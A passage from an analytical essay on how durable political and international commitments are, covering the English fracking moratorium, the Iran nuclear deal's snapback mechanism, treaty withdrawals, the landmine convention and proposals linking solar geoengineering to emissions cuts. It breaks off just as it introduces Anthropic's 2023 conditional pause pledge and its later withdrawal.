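*Energy Independence Bill* (Holder, 2026) reports that the bill aims to block fracking permanently. The energy minister, Martin McCluskey, told parliament in September that the bill would fulfil the promise by ending new oil and gas licences, including those that companies could use to frack for shale gas, according to *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (Hayhurst, 2026). If that is all the bill does, a company that already holds a licence would still be held back only by the presumption against consents, which a future minister could drop as Rees-Mogg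 did.

The moratorium also leaves out some fracking. The legal definition covers operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in a single stage or 10,000 in total. Companies want to use smaller amounts at three sites in Yorkshire and Lincolnshire. McCluskey said there was no clear evidence that these operations cause tremors people can feel, and that they target different kinds of rock. Earlier in the same debate, the Labour MP for one of the areas had said there was strong evidence that small-scale fracking carries the same risks as large operations. Regulators can measure volume easily, but a company can design its work to stay below the limit.

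Many people may not know how weak the protection is. *Ban fracking – permanently*, by the campaign group 350.org, says most people think Britain banned fracking years ago, though it cites no survey. News reports have often called the moratorium a ban, which makes the mistake understandable. Friends of the Earth's *Tell the Prime Minister to make the fracking ban permanent* warns supporters that a future government could easily end the moratorium, and names Reform UK, which has promised to support fracking. Truss's government needed only a written statement to lift it. A Reform government with a majority could still repeal a full statutory ban, but it would have to do so through parliament, where opponents could delay and amend the bill.

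## The Iran nuclear agreement and what makes treaties last

A British minister could lift the fracking moratorium with a written statement. Breaking a promise to other governments ought to be harder, because they can retaliate, but there is rarely a court that can make a government keep its word. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to make up for the lack of a court through careful drafting. They gave the countries that distrusted Iran the power to restore UN sanctions without any other country being able to block them, and this worked as intended ten years later. But the agreement had no similar provision to keep the United States in, and the United States left in less than three years.

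### Enrichment limits in return for sanctions relief

Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a nuclear weapon typically needs about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either use. Iran has always said its nuclear programme is peaceful, but many governments doubted it, and from 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions.

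In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Iran could continue to enrich uranium within limits and under inspection, and the others would lift their nuclear sanctions. The main limits appear in the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*:

| Commitment | Length | Due to end |
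|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | 10 years | January 2026 |
| No enrichment above 3.67 percent, and none outside the Natanz site | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No more than 300 kg of enriched uranium | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No uranium at Fordow, a site inside a mountain | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Continuous monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years | January 2036 |
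| Continuous monitoring of uranium mines and mills | 25 years | January 2041 |

The American ambassador told the Security Council that Iran would lose two thirds of its centrifuges and 98 percent of its enriched uranium under the agreement, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The remaining uranium would be too little for one weapon, while the earlier stockpile could have supplied ten. US officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a weapon, up from two or three months.

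The sanctions on Iran stayed in place until the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, confirmed that Iran had dismantled the extra centrifuges, disposed of the surplus uranium and disabled the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. The IAEA confirmed this on 16 January 2016, only six months after the deal. Iran could meet the condition by its own efforts, an outside body checked whether it had, and relief from the sanctions followed immediately.

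The limits on Iran ended on fixed dates, whether or not anyone was convinced that its programme was peaceful. An IAEA finding that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use would have brought some of the sanctions relief forward, but the limits would not have been extended without one. Critics said Iran could simply wait for the limits to end. The agreement's defenders replied that Iran would never have accepted permanent limits on enrichment, and that its promise not to build nuclear weapons had no end date.

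### How snapback defeated the veto

A Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. If the Council had simply lifted its sanctions and Iran had then cheated, Russia or China could have vetoed new ones. Western governments were unlikely to give up the sanctions on those terms.

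The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* set out a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring sanctions on Iran. Any country in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed such a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.

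Suppose France complains, and the other 14 members all want to keep the relief. France vetoes the resolution to continue it, so the relief ends and the sanctions return. Russia can't use its veto to prevent this, because it wants the resolution to pass. Under the ordinary procedure, Russia alone could block a resolution to restore sanctions, even if the other 14 members voted for it. Changing the default therefore lets a permanent member that wants the sanctions back use its veto to restore them.

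The legal scholar Galbraith (2021) calls such a clause a "trigger termination", because it lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. The Council had almost never used one before. Russia and China accepted the clause in 2015, when they wanted the agreement, and could not withdraw their acceptance later without the Western members' consent. This is a neat solution to time inconsistency, because the clause did not depend on Russia and China still wanting to honour their promise when it fell due.

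Snapback also had weaknesses. The country that complained effectively judged its own complaint, because the resolution required only that it believe there had been a serious breach. The penalty could not be scaled to the breach either. The resolution recorded Iran's warning that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments, so a government that used snapback over a modest breach could expect to lose the whole agreement.

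### The American exit and Iran's breaches

On 8 May 2018, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the agreement and would restore its own sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. The Security Council received IAEA reports in February and May of that year (United Nations, 2018). Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, published by an American research group sceptical of the deal, judged after two years that Iran was "largely adhering" to the restrictions but overstepping some of them. In 2016, for instance, Iran twice held slightly more than the agreed 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use.

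Trump's main complaints, however, were that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. All of this was already true in 2015, and the important change since then was that the United States had a new president.

In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister replied that revoking it would violate international law. The senators turned out to be better judges of how binding the American promise was. President Obama had not submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, which would have required a two-thirds majority. He would not have got that majority, since 58 of the 100 senators voted in September 2015 to advance a resolution rejecting the deal, two short of the 60 they needed.

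Leaving did the United States little harm in the short term. The European governments stayed in the agreement and protested, but American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so most large European firms left the country anyway. Iran lost most of its oil sales. Using snapback against the United States would have brought back sanctions on Iran itself, so its only real way to retaliate was to break its own promises.

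After waiting a year, Iran announced in May 2019 that it would drop some commitments every 60 days and reverse these steps if it received the promised economic benefits. It exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and on enrichment that July and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. In January 2020 it abandoned all limits on the number of centrifuges. The gradual approach gave the Europeans time to offer something, but they could not compensate for American sanctions.

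In 2021 Iran cut back inspections and began enriching uranium to 20 and then 60 percent. The head of the IAEA said in July 2022 that the programme was "galloping ahead" while his agency had "very limited visibility", according to The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*. The monitoring was supposed to last 20 or 25 years, but it lasted only about five because Iran had lost its reason to cooperate.

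### Sanctions return in 2025

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members rejected this argument, the Council's president declined to act, and most governments ignored the American announcement that the sanctions were back. Although the procedure was automatic on paper, other countries still had to accept that the country invoking it had the right to do so.

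In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The agency estimated that just before the attacks Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August. They had offered to postpone it if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for the enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

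On 19 September only four Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, so the measure failed without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the sanctions until 18 April 2026, described in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September because that was the default unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Under the ordinary procedure, Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed them.

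An expiry date also strongly influenced the timing. Snapback was due to lapse on 18 October 2025, and the Europeans triggered it seven weeks earlier. They had been able to do so since Iran's first breaches in 2019 but had held back, presumably because they still hoped to save the agreement. As with the Swiss moratorium on GM crops, the approaching date forced a decision, but here the power to punish was about to expire, which created pressure to use it.

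Restoring the sanctions did not bring Iran back within the limits. Iran's UN mission maintains that the European notification had no legal effect, partly because the three countries bypassed the agreement's dispute procedure. Russia and China also reject the return of the sanctions, and although they could not veto it under snapback, the mechanism could not make them enforce the sanctions.

Nuclear sites came under attack again in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect. Inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed in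 June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

### How often states leave treaties

The American exit from the Iran deal was unusually prominent, so it may be a poor guide to how international promises generally fare. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties (those with three or more parties) between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 percent, had ever had a member withdraw.

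Helfer himself stressed that withdrawal was more common than many scholars had assumed. Since 1975, a state had left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. Older treaties had lost members more often, and 14 percent of those concluded between 1945 and 1949 had seen at least one withdrawal. His count also leaves out threats to withdraw, which can get a treaty changed without anyone leaving. But some withdrawals are routine, as when a state leaves an outdated treaty and joins its replacement.

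Even so, we can't conclude from the low numbers that states keep their promises. A government can break a treaty without leaving it, as Iran openly did when it exceeded its limits after 2019.

### Do formal treaties last longer?

The United States makes binding international agreements in two main ways. A treaty needs approval from two thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement usually needs only a simple majority in both houses of Congress, often through a law passed in advance, and a president can make some alone. Both count as treaties in international law. The Iran deal was weaker than either because the American government regarded it as a political arrangement that created no legal obligation.

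Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long treaties and executive agreements last. It covers the 7,966 agreements made between 1982 and 2012 that appear in the State Department's official list of agreements in force. About 5 percent were treaties. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended if it dropped off the list from one year to the next, and about 20 percent did.

He analysed these data with a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. In simplified form, the model is

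h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βT + controls)

where h(t) is the risk that an agreement ends at age t if it has lasted until then, h₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age, and T is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. If β is negative, treaties are less likely to end. The controls included the president who signed the agreement, its subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate.

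Treaties lasted much longer than executive agreements in every version of the model. A typical agreement in the data (a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan) would have about a 15 percent chance of ending within the period as a treaty and about a 50 percent chance as an executive agreement.

Nyarko's explanation is that a president who goes to the trouble of winning over two thirds of the Senate must be serious about the promise. If so, the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements should be larger when the Senate is hostile and a treaty is harder to get. He found that a treaty's risk of ending was about 27 percent of a comparable executive agreement's when the president had little Senate support (β = −1.315) and 31 percent when the president had more (β = −1.171). The difference is in the expected direction but small, and Nyarko calls this evidence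 preliminary.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out how long each agreement was supposed to last. Many American executive agreements were short deals to supply food aid, with quantities that both sides wanted to revise every few years. Nyarko's method treats a deal that expires on schedule the same as one that a government withdraws from. In Koremenos's own random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 involved the United States, and the executive agreements among those 76 were much more likely than the treaties to have a planned end.

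This is a serious problem for Nyarko's result. His controls for subject and partner country address part of it, since food aid deals resemble one another, but they can't separate planned endings from broken promises. Broad political support may also make an agreement both easier to pass as a treaty and more likely to last. The Iran deal never had that support, so it could not have passed as a treaty. A treaty also doesn't bind a president very tightly. In 2019 Trump withdrew, without asking the Senate again, from a 1987 treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles that the Senate had approved by 93 votes to 5.

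### End dates, exits and escape clauses

Most international agreements contain a way out. In the sample used in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016), 70 percent of agreements let members withdraw and 19 percent have an escape clause. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) adds that the typical agreement has a limited duration, with such limits in just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of economic ones.

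States weaken their own promises with exit clauses, Helfer argues, because governments are more willing to sign a treaty, and perhaps to promise more, when they can leave if it turns out badly. After signing, though, a country that expects its partners to leave has less reason to spend money on complying, and governments with an easy exit are tempted to use it whenever compliance becomes inconvenient.

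Koremenos also argues that a limited duration can make a promise more credible. Her best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which divided the export market among producers. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with growing harvests did not. They could agree on shares for a few years because they knew they would bargain again. They renegotiated in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the last. A permanent agreement would probably have failed or never been reached.

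Her argument partly supports the end dates in the Iran agreement, since a government may keep a ten-year promise when it would break a permanent one. But the coffee producers had a habit of renegotiating and a shared interest in high prices. Iran and the United States had neither, and the first limits had only recently taken effect when a new American president decided that their expiry made the whole deal worthless.

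### Does a legal promise change what people support?

A president may hesitate to break an agreement if voters would object. In "Reputation and the Effect of International Law on Preferences and Beliefs" (2008), the political scientist Michael Tomz used survey experiments to test whether they would. He described a policy to people and told some of them, chosen at random, that it would violate international law. Those people were far more likely to oppose the policy than the others. Because the choice was random, the difference must come from the legal information rather than from, say, political differences between the groups.

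In the earlier model's terms, public disapproval is part of R, the penalty for breaking a promise. Foreign governments that know about this disapproval have some reason to believe the promise.

Later experiments suggest that the effect has limits. Stephen Chaudoin found in 2014 that breaking a trade agreement mainly bothered people who had no strong opinion about the trade policy. People who strongly favored or opposed protection from imports judged the leader by the policy and cared little about the agreement. In 2016 Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg asked Americans about torture, which a slight majority of their comparison group supported. Telling people that torture violated international law or the US Constitution did not significantly reduce their support.

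A legal promise therefore seems to help most when the public does not feel strongly about the issue. This is a problem for promises about dangerous technologies, because people tend to form strong opinions in a crisis, when the promise matters most. Surveys also can't show whether anyone would change their vote over a broken treaty. The Republican senators who warned Iran in 2015 evidently did not expect their voters to punish them.

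### Five countries leave the landmine convention

The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines bans members from using, making or stockpiling them. About 165 countries had joined by 2025. Finland, one of the later members, had destroyed roughly a million mines by 2015.

A member can withdraw, but it must give the others "a full explanation of the reasons" (quoted in Helfer) and then wait six months. If the country is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. Unlike an ordinary escape clause, this one makes the promise most binding in an emergency. The drafters had a good reason for this, because armies lay mines mostly during wars.

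After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, five of Russia's neighbours decided to leave the convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. They argued that they needed every available means of defence against Russia, which had never joined the convention. Withdrawal had overwhelming support at home, and the Finnish parliament approved it by 157 to 18.

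The convention did bind all five countries to some extent. They followed its rules for leaving, which required them to wait six months and justify their decision publicly. Finland's earlier compliance also meant it had no old mines left to take out of storage. But the clause on armed conflict probably encouraged the five to leave early, because a country that waited until Russia attacked would have been unable to leave.

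Ukraine, also a member, was already at war and so could not withdraw. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention instead. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several other members objected.

A clause letting members suspend the mine ban if they were invaded might have kept the five countries in the treaty longer. It would also have weakened the ban, because those countries would have wanted to stockpile mines and train soldiers in advance, and many governments at war could claim to have been invaded. Drafters have to choose between losing some members before a crisis and letting members suspend their obligations during one.

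The withdrawals also bear on an old doubt about the success of treaties. In "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may comply with most treaties because the treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. Koremenos makes a similar point against Nyarko, noting that the coffee agreements, which expired, arguably required more of the United States than the permanent convention against racial discrimination, which is still in force.

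The landmine convention supports this objection. Only about 3 percent of its members left in 2025 and 2026, but most members had no plans to use mines, so they gave up almost nothing by staying. Six European members of NATO, the Western military alliance, have a land border with Russia, and five of them left the convention. The low overall rate of departure is therefore weak evidence of how well the promise holds when members have more to give up by keeping it.

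A treaty can achieve something even if it later collapses or loses members. The Ottawa Convention on landmines led Finland and others to destroy millions of mines, and the Iran agreement removed most of Iran's enriched uranium for several years before it collapsed. States may also stay in a treaty when complying becomes a greater burden. Norway, which borders Russia as Finland does, stayed in the landmine convention.

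## Proposals to tie solar geoengineering to emissions cuts

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Several scholars have proposed that governments tie it to cuts in greenhouse gas emissions (mitigation). The technology still exists mainly in computer models, so governments could agree on conditions before anyone depends on it, whereas many states already had landmines or centrifuges when they made promises about them. Governments have not adopted any of the proposals, and most share the flaw that leaders would have to keep their promise just when they most wanted to break it.

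### A cheap and partial remedy

The best-studied method would imitate volcanic eruptions by using aircraft to release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would turn into fine droplets that scatter sunlight. The droplets stay there for more than a year and a half, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Parson and Keith (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering*, estimate that if emissions followed a moderately low path, stopping further warming after 2030 would cost a few billion dollars a year, rising to about $10 billion by 2050. States could perhaps cool the planet by 0.1°C within a decade, but cooling it by 1°C would first require at least one to two decades of aircraft development. Carbon dioxide would still build up and acidify the oceans, rainfall might shift, and no country could keep the effects within its own borders.

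A cheap way to cool the planet gives politicians an excuse to put off expensive cuts. Writers often call this worry "moral hazard", an insurance term for the carelessness of people who know they are covered. The worry was already around in 1992, and in 2001 it helped defeat a proposal inside the White House to fund research. Lin (2013), a legal scholar, argues that people tend to overrate technical fixes, and that oil companies and utilities would profit from encouraging them. He notes that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had financed attacks on climate science while its scholars promoted geoengineering research. The policy brief *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* calls the effect "clearly real" and expects vested interests to exploit it, but does not accept this as a reason to avoid research.

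### Does the prospect of geoengineering weaken support for cuts?

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, tested the worry with a game played for real money. They put 120 students in groups of three and reshuffled the groups after each of 15 rounds. In every round, each student had 100 units of game money and could invest some of it in protecting the group from a coming disaster. This investment stood for mitigation, and the more the group invested, the less each member lost.

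For 57 of the students, the rules changed after the fifth round. After seeing how much their group had invested, each student could choose a level of geoengineering at no cost, and the highest level anyone chose applied to all three. Geoengineering could prevent only part of the losses. The players also had different ideal levels, so too much could hurt them as well as too little.

In the first five rounds, the students who would later get the geoengineering option invested an average of 48.1 units in mitigation, and the others invested 47.7. In the remaining rounds, students with the option invested 41 units and those without it 32.6. Investment fell in both groups, as it usually does in such games, but less where geoengineering was available. Students with the option may have been protecting themselves from one another's use of it. The average level of geoengineering was 25 percent above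 what was best for the group, and in about 80 percent of cases the player who preferred the most geoengineering was responsible. By investing more in mitigation, the others could reduce the need for geoengineering and the harm it might do them.

*Climate Intervention and Mitigation* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2026) reports a similar game that varied how well the technology worked and how certain its effects were. Having the option to use geoengineering again generally raised mitigation, but mitigation fell significantly as the technology became more effective and its effects more certain. Players who stood to gain most from geoengineering tended to invest less in mitigation, while those it could harm invested more. Since researchers are trying to make the technology more effective and predictable, the reassuring result from 2022 may hold only while geoengineering still seems relatively ineffective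 and unpredictable.

Surveys have mostly found that hearing about geoengineering has little effect on support for emissions cuts. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, gave some of 2,284 Americans information about geoengineering. To measure behavior as well as stated views, the study let participants donate money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. The information did not significantly change donations, clicks, support for a carbon tax or intentions to cut personal emissions, and the data were good enough to rule out a large effect.

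In April 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago asked 2,509 US residents about eight climate policies. Those who had read a balanced description of geoengineering supported the policies about as much as those who hadn't. But they were more inclined to think that without emissions cuts the world might have to use unproven technologies with harmful consequences, and less confident that technology could solve the problem without cuts. The wording of the description seems to matter, since Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that a very optimistic one could reduce Americans' support for cuts.

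These results count against a simple version of the worry, in which ordinary people hear about geoengineering and lose interest in cutting emissions. They also count somewhat against Lin, who expects psychological biases and cultural values to make the public overconfident in geoengineering. But he also expects industries and politicians to exploit that overconfidence, and reading a few paragraphs in a survey does little to simulate years of lobbying. The experiments did not test the proposed remedy, because no participants had to cut emissions before they were allowed to use geoengineering.

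### Tying research to climate action

In his own proposal, Lin suggests that the many countries wary of geoengineering might tolerate some of it if the countries that want it did more about climate change in other ways. For example, they could pledge to spend twenty dollars on adaptation, meaning preparation for the effects of climate change, for every dollar spent on geoengineering research. He also suggests that states could agree to make any use of geoengineering depend on specified mitigation measures.

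The countries doing the research would be making a promise to the countries that distrust it. Lin recognises that they might break that promise once geoengineering was under way, so he wants action that others can verify up front. Adaptation funding meets this requirement because a government can pay it before releasing the research grant. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended a research programme of $100–200 million over five years, which would bring $2–4 billion for adaptation at Lin's ratio. That would help the recipients, but it is too little to make any large country change its energy system.

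Jesse Reynolds, who studies the governance of geoengineering, objects that Lin does not explain why states would accept such terms when their interests have not otherwise changed. He proposes that countries with a research programme invite others to join it in return for further emissions cuts. Those that joined would get access to money, expertise and results, and a say in what to study. Both sides could deliver at about the same time, so this promise would be fairly easy to keep.

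The offer appeals most to countries that can do least in return. Reynolds puts the direct value of membership at perhaps tens of millions of dollars per country. Rich, high-emitting countries could fund their own research, while poorer ones would value the help more but have fewer emissions to cut. Excluding countries that refuse would also go against the openness that scientists expect, and any knowledge that leaked to them would be hard to take back.

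### Withholding geoengineering until emissions fall

In 2012, the philosopher Gregor Betz suggested a more demanding rule that would forbid the use of geoengineering until emissions had fallen to a set level. Later accounts disagree about the level. Lin gives it as a 90 percent cut in emissions, and Reynolds as a fall to 90 percent of 1990 emissions. Emissions could fall enough to meet the target in Reynolds's account and still be far above the one in Lin's.

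Parson (2013) developed the idea in *Climate Engineering in Global Climate Governance* as one of four ways to link geoengineering with mitigation. In this approach, which he calls Reverse Linkage, states promise one another to withhold geoengineering, however bad the climate becomes, unless they have together made the agreed emissions cuts. The prospect of facing severe warming without geoengineering is meant to make them cut emissions early.

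Suppose the major powers agree in 2030 that they will not use geoengineering unless they have halved their emissions by 2060. By 2060 they have missed the target and are suffering deadly heatwaves and failed harvests. Further cuts would help only over decades, but geoengineering could lower temperatures within a year or two if the aircraft were ready. Refusing to use it would not remove any of the carbon dioxide emitted since 2030. The promise was meant to change what governments did before 2060, and it can no longer do that, so the leaders of 2060 have little reason to keep it. The leaders of 2030 can foresee this. If they expect their successors to use geoengineering anyway, the agreement gives them no reason to cut emissions.

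This is an unusually severe case of time inconsistency. In England, the fracking moratorium became harder to keep because of a war that had nothing to do with earthquakes. Under Reverse Linkage, failing to cut emissions enough would itself make the promise harder to keep, because the less states cut, the hotter it gets and the more they want relief. States would also be punishing themselves by keeping the promise, and hardly anyone outside the agreement would want to hold them to it.

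Parson concedes that the scenario requires "some suspension of disbelief", but describes a setting where the threat might be credible. If voters in the countries able to deploy geoengineering were strongly against it, their governments would struggle to get it approved. Approval might be easier to get if they had already made serious emissions cuts, since fewer people would suspect them of looking for an excuse. Even after such cuts, warming could be severe if the climate turned out to be more sensitive than scientists expected. Geoengineering would then be available only to states that had cut their emissions.

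That is possible, but the opposition would have to last through an emergency that geoengineering could relieve. If it were that strong, governments would probably refuse geoengineering even without an agreement, so it is unclear how much the promise would add.

Even a promise that states were sure to keep would have two other problems. The states that must meet the target also set it, so they can most easily keep the option of geoengineering by choosing a target they will meet anyway. And because the target is collective, each state can hope that the others will cut emissions enough to meet it.

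The opposite arrangement, Parson's Plan B Linkage, is close to what many people already assume will happen. States would try to cut emissions, develop geoengineering in the meantime and agree to use it if climate change becomes severe. They could easily keep this promise, but it would encourage cuts only if they feared geoengineering more than the warming it was meant to relieve. The Chicago survey suggests that the idea alarms some people, though not enough to change which policies they support.

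### Starting small, with a condition every year

Parson's Real-time Linkage is meant to close the gap of several decades between the cuts and the reward. States would start geoengineering soon, at low intensity, while making steep cuts in emissions. They might slightly reduce global warming for a while or address a regional problem such as the loss of Arctic sea ice. They would promise one another to continue geoengineering only as long as the cuts continued, which they could check every year. Opponents of geoengineering would accept a little of it to get the cuts, and opponents of the cuts would get some protection from climate change while still in office.

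Reynolds doubts that states would keep this promise either. If the cuts fell short, states would have to give up something that was reducing their climate risks, so they might set low targets they were sure to meet.

The size of the programme makes this harder. Stopping a programme that cools the planet by 0.1°C would do states little harm, so they might well do it, but for the same reason the threat would not lead them to cut emissions much. The threat to stop one that cools the planet by 1°C would be serious, but hardly any government would carry it out, because the droplets would fall out of the atmosphere within a few years and the hidden warming would return quickly. A programme of intermediate size might make the threat both painful and believable, but nobody has shown this.

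The states would also still judge their cuts collectively. In Parson's Pay to Play Linkage, by contrast, each state must meet its own target to vote on how much geoengineering the group does, where, and how. A state that relied on others' cuts would lose its vote, even if the programme continued.

The members would have to be willing to exclude a state that missed its target. If all states wanted much the same programme, exclusion would be easy but would have little effect, because the others would choose what the excluded state wanted anyway. If they wanted very different programmes, exclusion would matter a great deal, but a major power might not accept a climate designed without regard to its interests. Parson thinks the arrangement might work best between these extremes, and that the threat of exclusion is most credible when a large group makes it against a small, weak state. But the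 large emitters whose cuts matter most are also the hardest to exclude. Reynolds adds that a state that wanted more cooling than the group did could add its own, so a vote would mostly appeal to states that wanted less.

### A right to act if others fail

The proposal that Reynolds prefers, Authority to Act Linkage, relies on a threat that the promisor would like to carry out. One or more states declare that they have the right to use geoengineering if they have met their own mitigation targets and the rest of the world has not, and promise not to use it otherwise. They set the targets for themselves and for everyone else. Other countries have a reason to cut emissions if they dislike someone else adjusting their climate, and the states making the promise have to cut their own emissions to keep the option of using geoengineering.

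Reynolds considers four outcomes:

| States making the promise | Other states | Does the promise allow geoengineering? | Temptation to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet their targets | Meet theirs | No | Lowest, though the climate may still be worse than expected |
| Miss their targets | Meet theirs | No | Higher |
| Meet their targets | Miss theirs | Yes | None, since they may go ahead |
| Miss their targets | Miss theirs | No | Highest |

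The threat is believable in the third row because the promising states have done their part and geoengineering may well benefit them. The proposal is weakest in the fourth row, where everyone has failed, warming is at its worst, and states that wanted geoengineering all along are supposed to give it up. This is Reverse Linkage again, and Reynolds calls the doubtful credibility of such restraint the greatest limitation of his proposal.

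This may do serious damage. If other states meet their targets, the states that made the promise are barred from using geoengineering, whether or not they have met their own targets. Meeting their own targets affects their right to use it only if the others fail. So if everyone expects them to break the promise in the fourth row, they gain nothing from meeting their targets except a better reputation. The pressure on other states depends on the promising states holding back in the first row, because other states have little reason to cut emissions if the geoengineering they want to avoid may happen anyway.

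Some theory supports the idea that a threat of this kind can work. *Mitigation strategies under the threat of solar radiation management* (Prieur, Quaas and Schumacher, 2019) models two regions, one of which would suffer more from climate change and would use geoengineering once total emissions passed a threshold. In the model, the other region might prefer to keep emissions below that threshold, even if it had to make all the cuts itself. This happens if the threshold is high enough for the cuts to be affordable and if geoengineering is likely to do the region enough harm. Calculations with real-world data suggested that this was plausible. The result also fits how the students behaved in the 2022 game. But neither the vulnerable region nor the students had promised to hold back, so this is evidence for the third row of the table, not the fourth.

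It is also unclear who could make the threat. Reynolds thinks geoengineering is cheap enough for many countries, and that a pledge from those most vulnerable to climate change would carry moral weight. Parson expects fewer than a dozen powers to be capable of geoengineering. Aircraft and airfields are easy to find and attack, so a state would need the military and diplomatic strength to keep operating against opposition. Parson and Keith point out that many more countries could manage a tiny programme, but its effect on the climate would be too small to detect at a national scale. If they are right, a credible threat would have to come from a great power, and other countries would be more likely to see it as bullying.

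A larger group would look more legitimate, but as it grew, its commitment would become more like the collective promise that states have no reason to keep. A state that simply wanted to use geoengineering could abuse the targets by setting easy ones for itself and impossible ones for others, then claiming it had no choice. Reynolds also acknowledges that the attempt could backfire if it led governments to think of geoengineering and emissions cuts as substitutes.

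### The 2010 decision on biodiversity

Governments have adopted one conditional restraint on geoengineering, but it is not tied to emissions targets. In a 2010 decision on climate change, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, asked governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place without an "adequate scientific basis" and proper consideration of the risks. The request applies until there are "science based, global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanisms". It exempts small studies in a controlled setting if researchers need specific data and have assessed the possible effects beforehand.

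On paper, nobody goes ahead by default. But the decision does not specify who judges whether the scientific basis is adequate, which makes it about as vague as the "compelling new evidence" that British ministers required for fracking. It is also legally weaker, because it only "invites" governments to consider this guidance. Parson and Keith conclude that it creates no legal obligations and is best understood as a statement of concern. The United States, one of the countries most able to develop the technology, is not a member of the convention.

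People nevertheless often describe the decision as a moratorium, which makes it seem more binding than its text supports. No state is known to have used solar geoengineering to cool the planet since 2010, but this is little evidence that the decision works, because the aircraft needed do not exist and no government has yet had to give up much by holding back.

Stronger rules have been hard to agree on. In 2022 a group of opponents called for an international non-use agreement that would also bar public research funding and all outdoor experiments. Parson and Keith think such demands may increase the danger, because a government that turned to geoengineering in a crisis would know less about it. The Climate Overshoot Commission, an independent panel, recommended in 2023 that governments support research but place a moratorium on large-scale use. Parson had made a similar suggestion ten years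 earlier, arguing that a moratorium on the largest interventions need not delay small experiments and might help them go ahead, because people would have less reason to fear that they would lead to full-scale use.

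## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

No government has tied geoengineering to emissions cuts, but in September 2023 the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a conditional commitment before the dangers it had in mind existed. It promised to pause work on more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It broadened the exceptions to this promise in 2024 and withdrew most of it in February 2026, without ever having paused under it. In November 2026 it nevertheless announced that it was delaying the training of its next model.

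### Safety levels and the first promise

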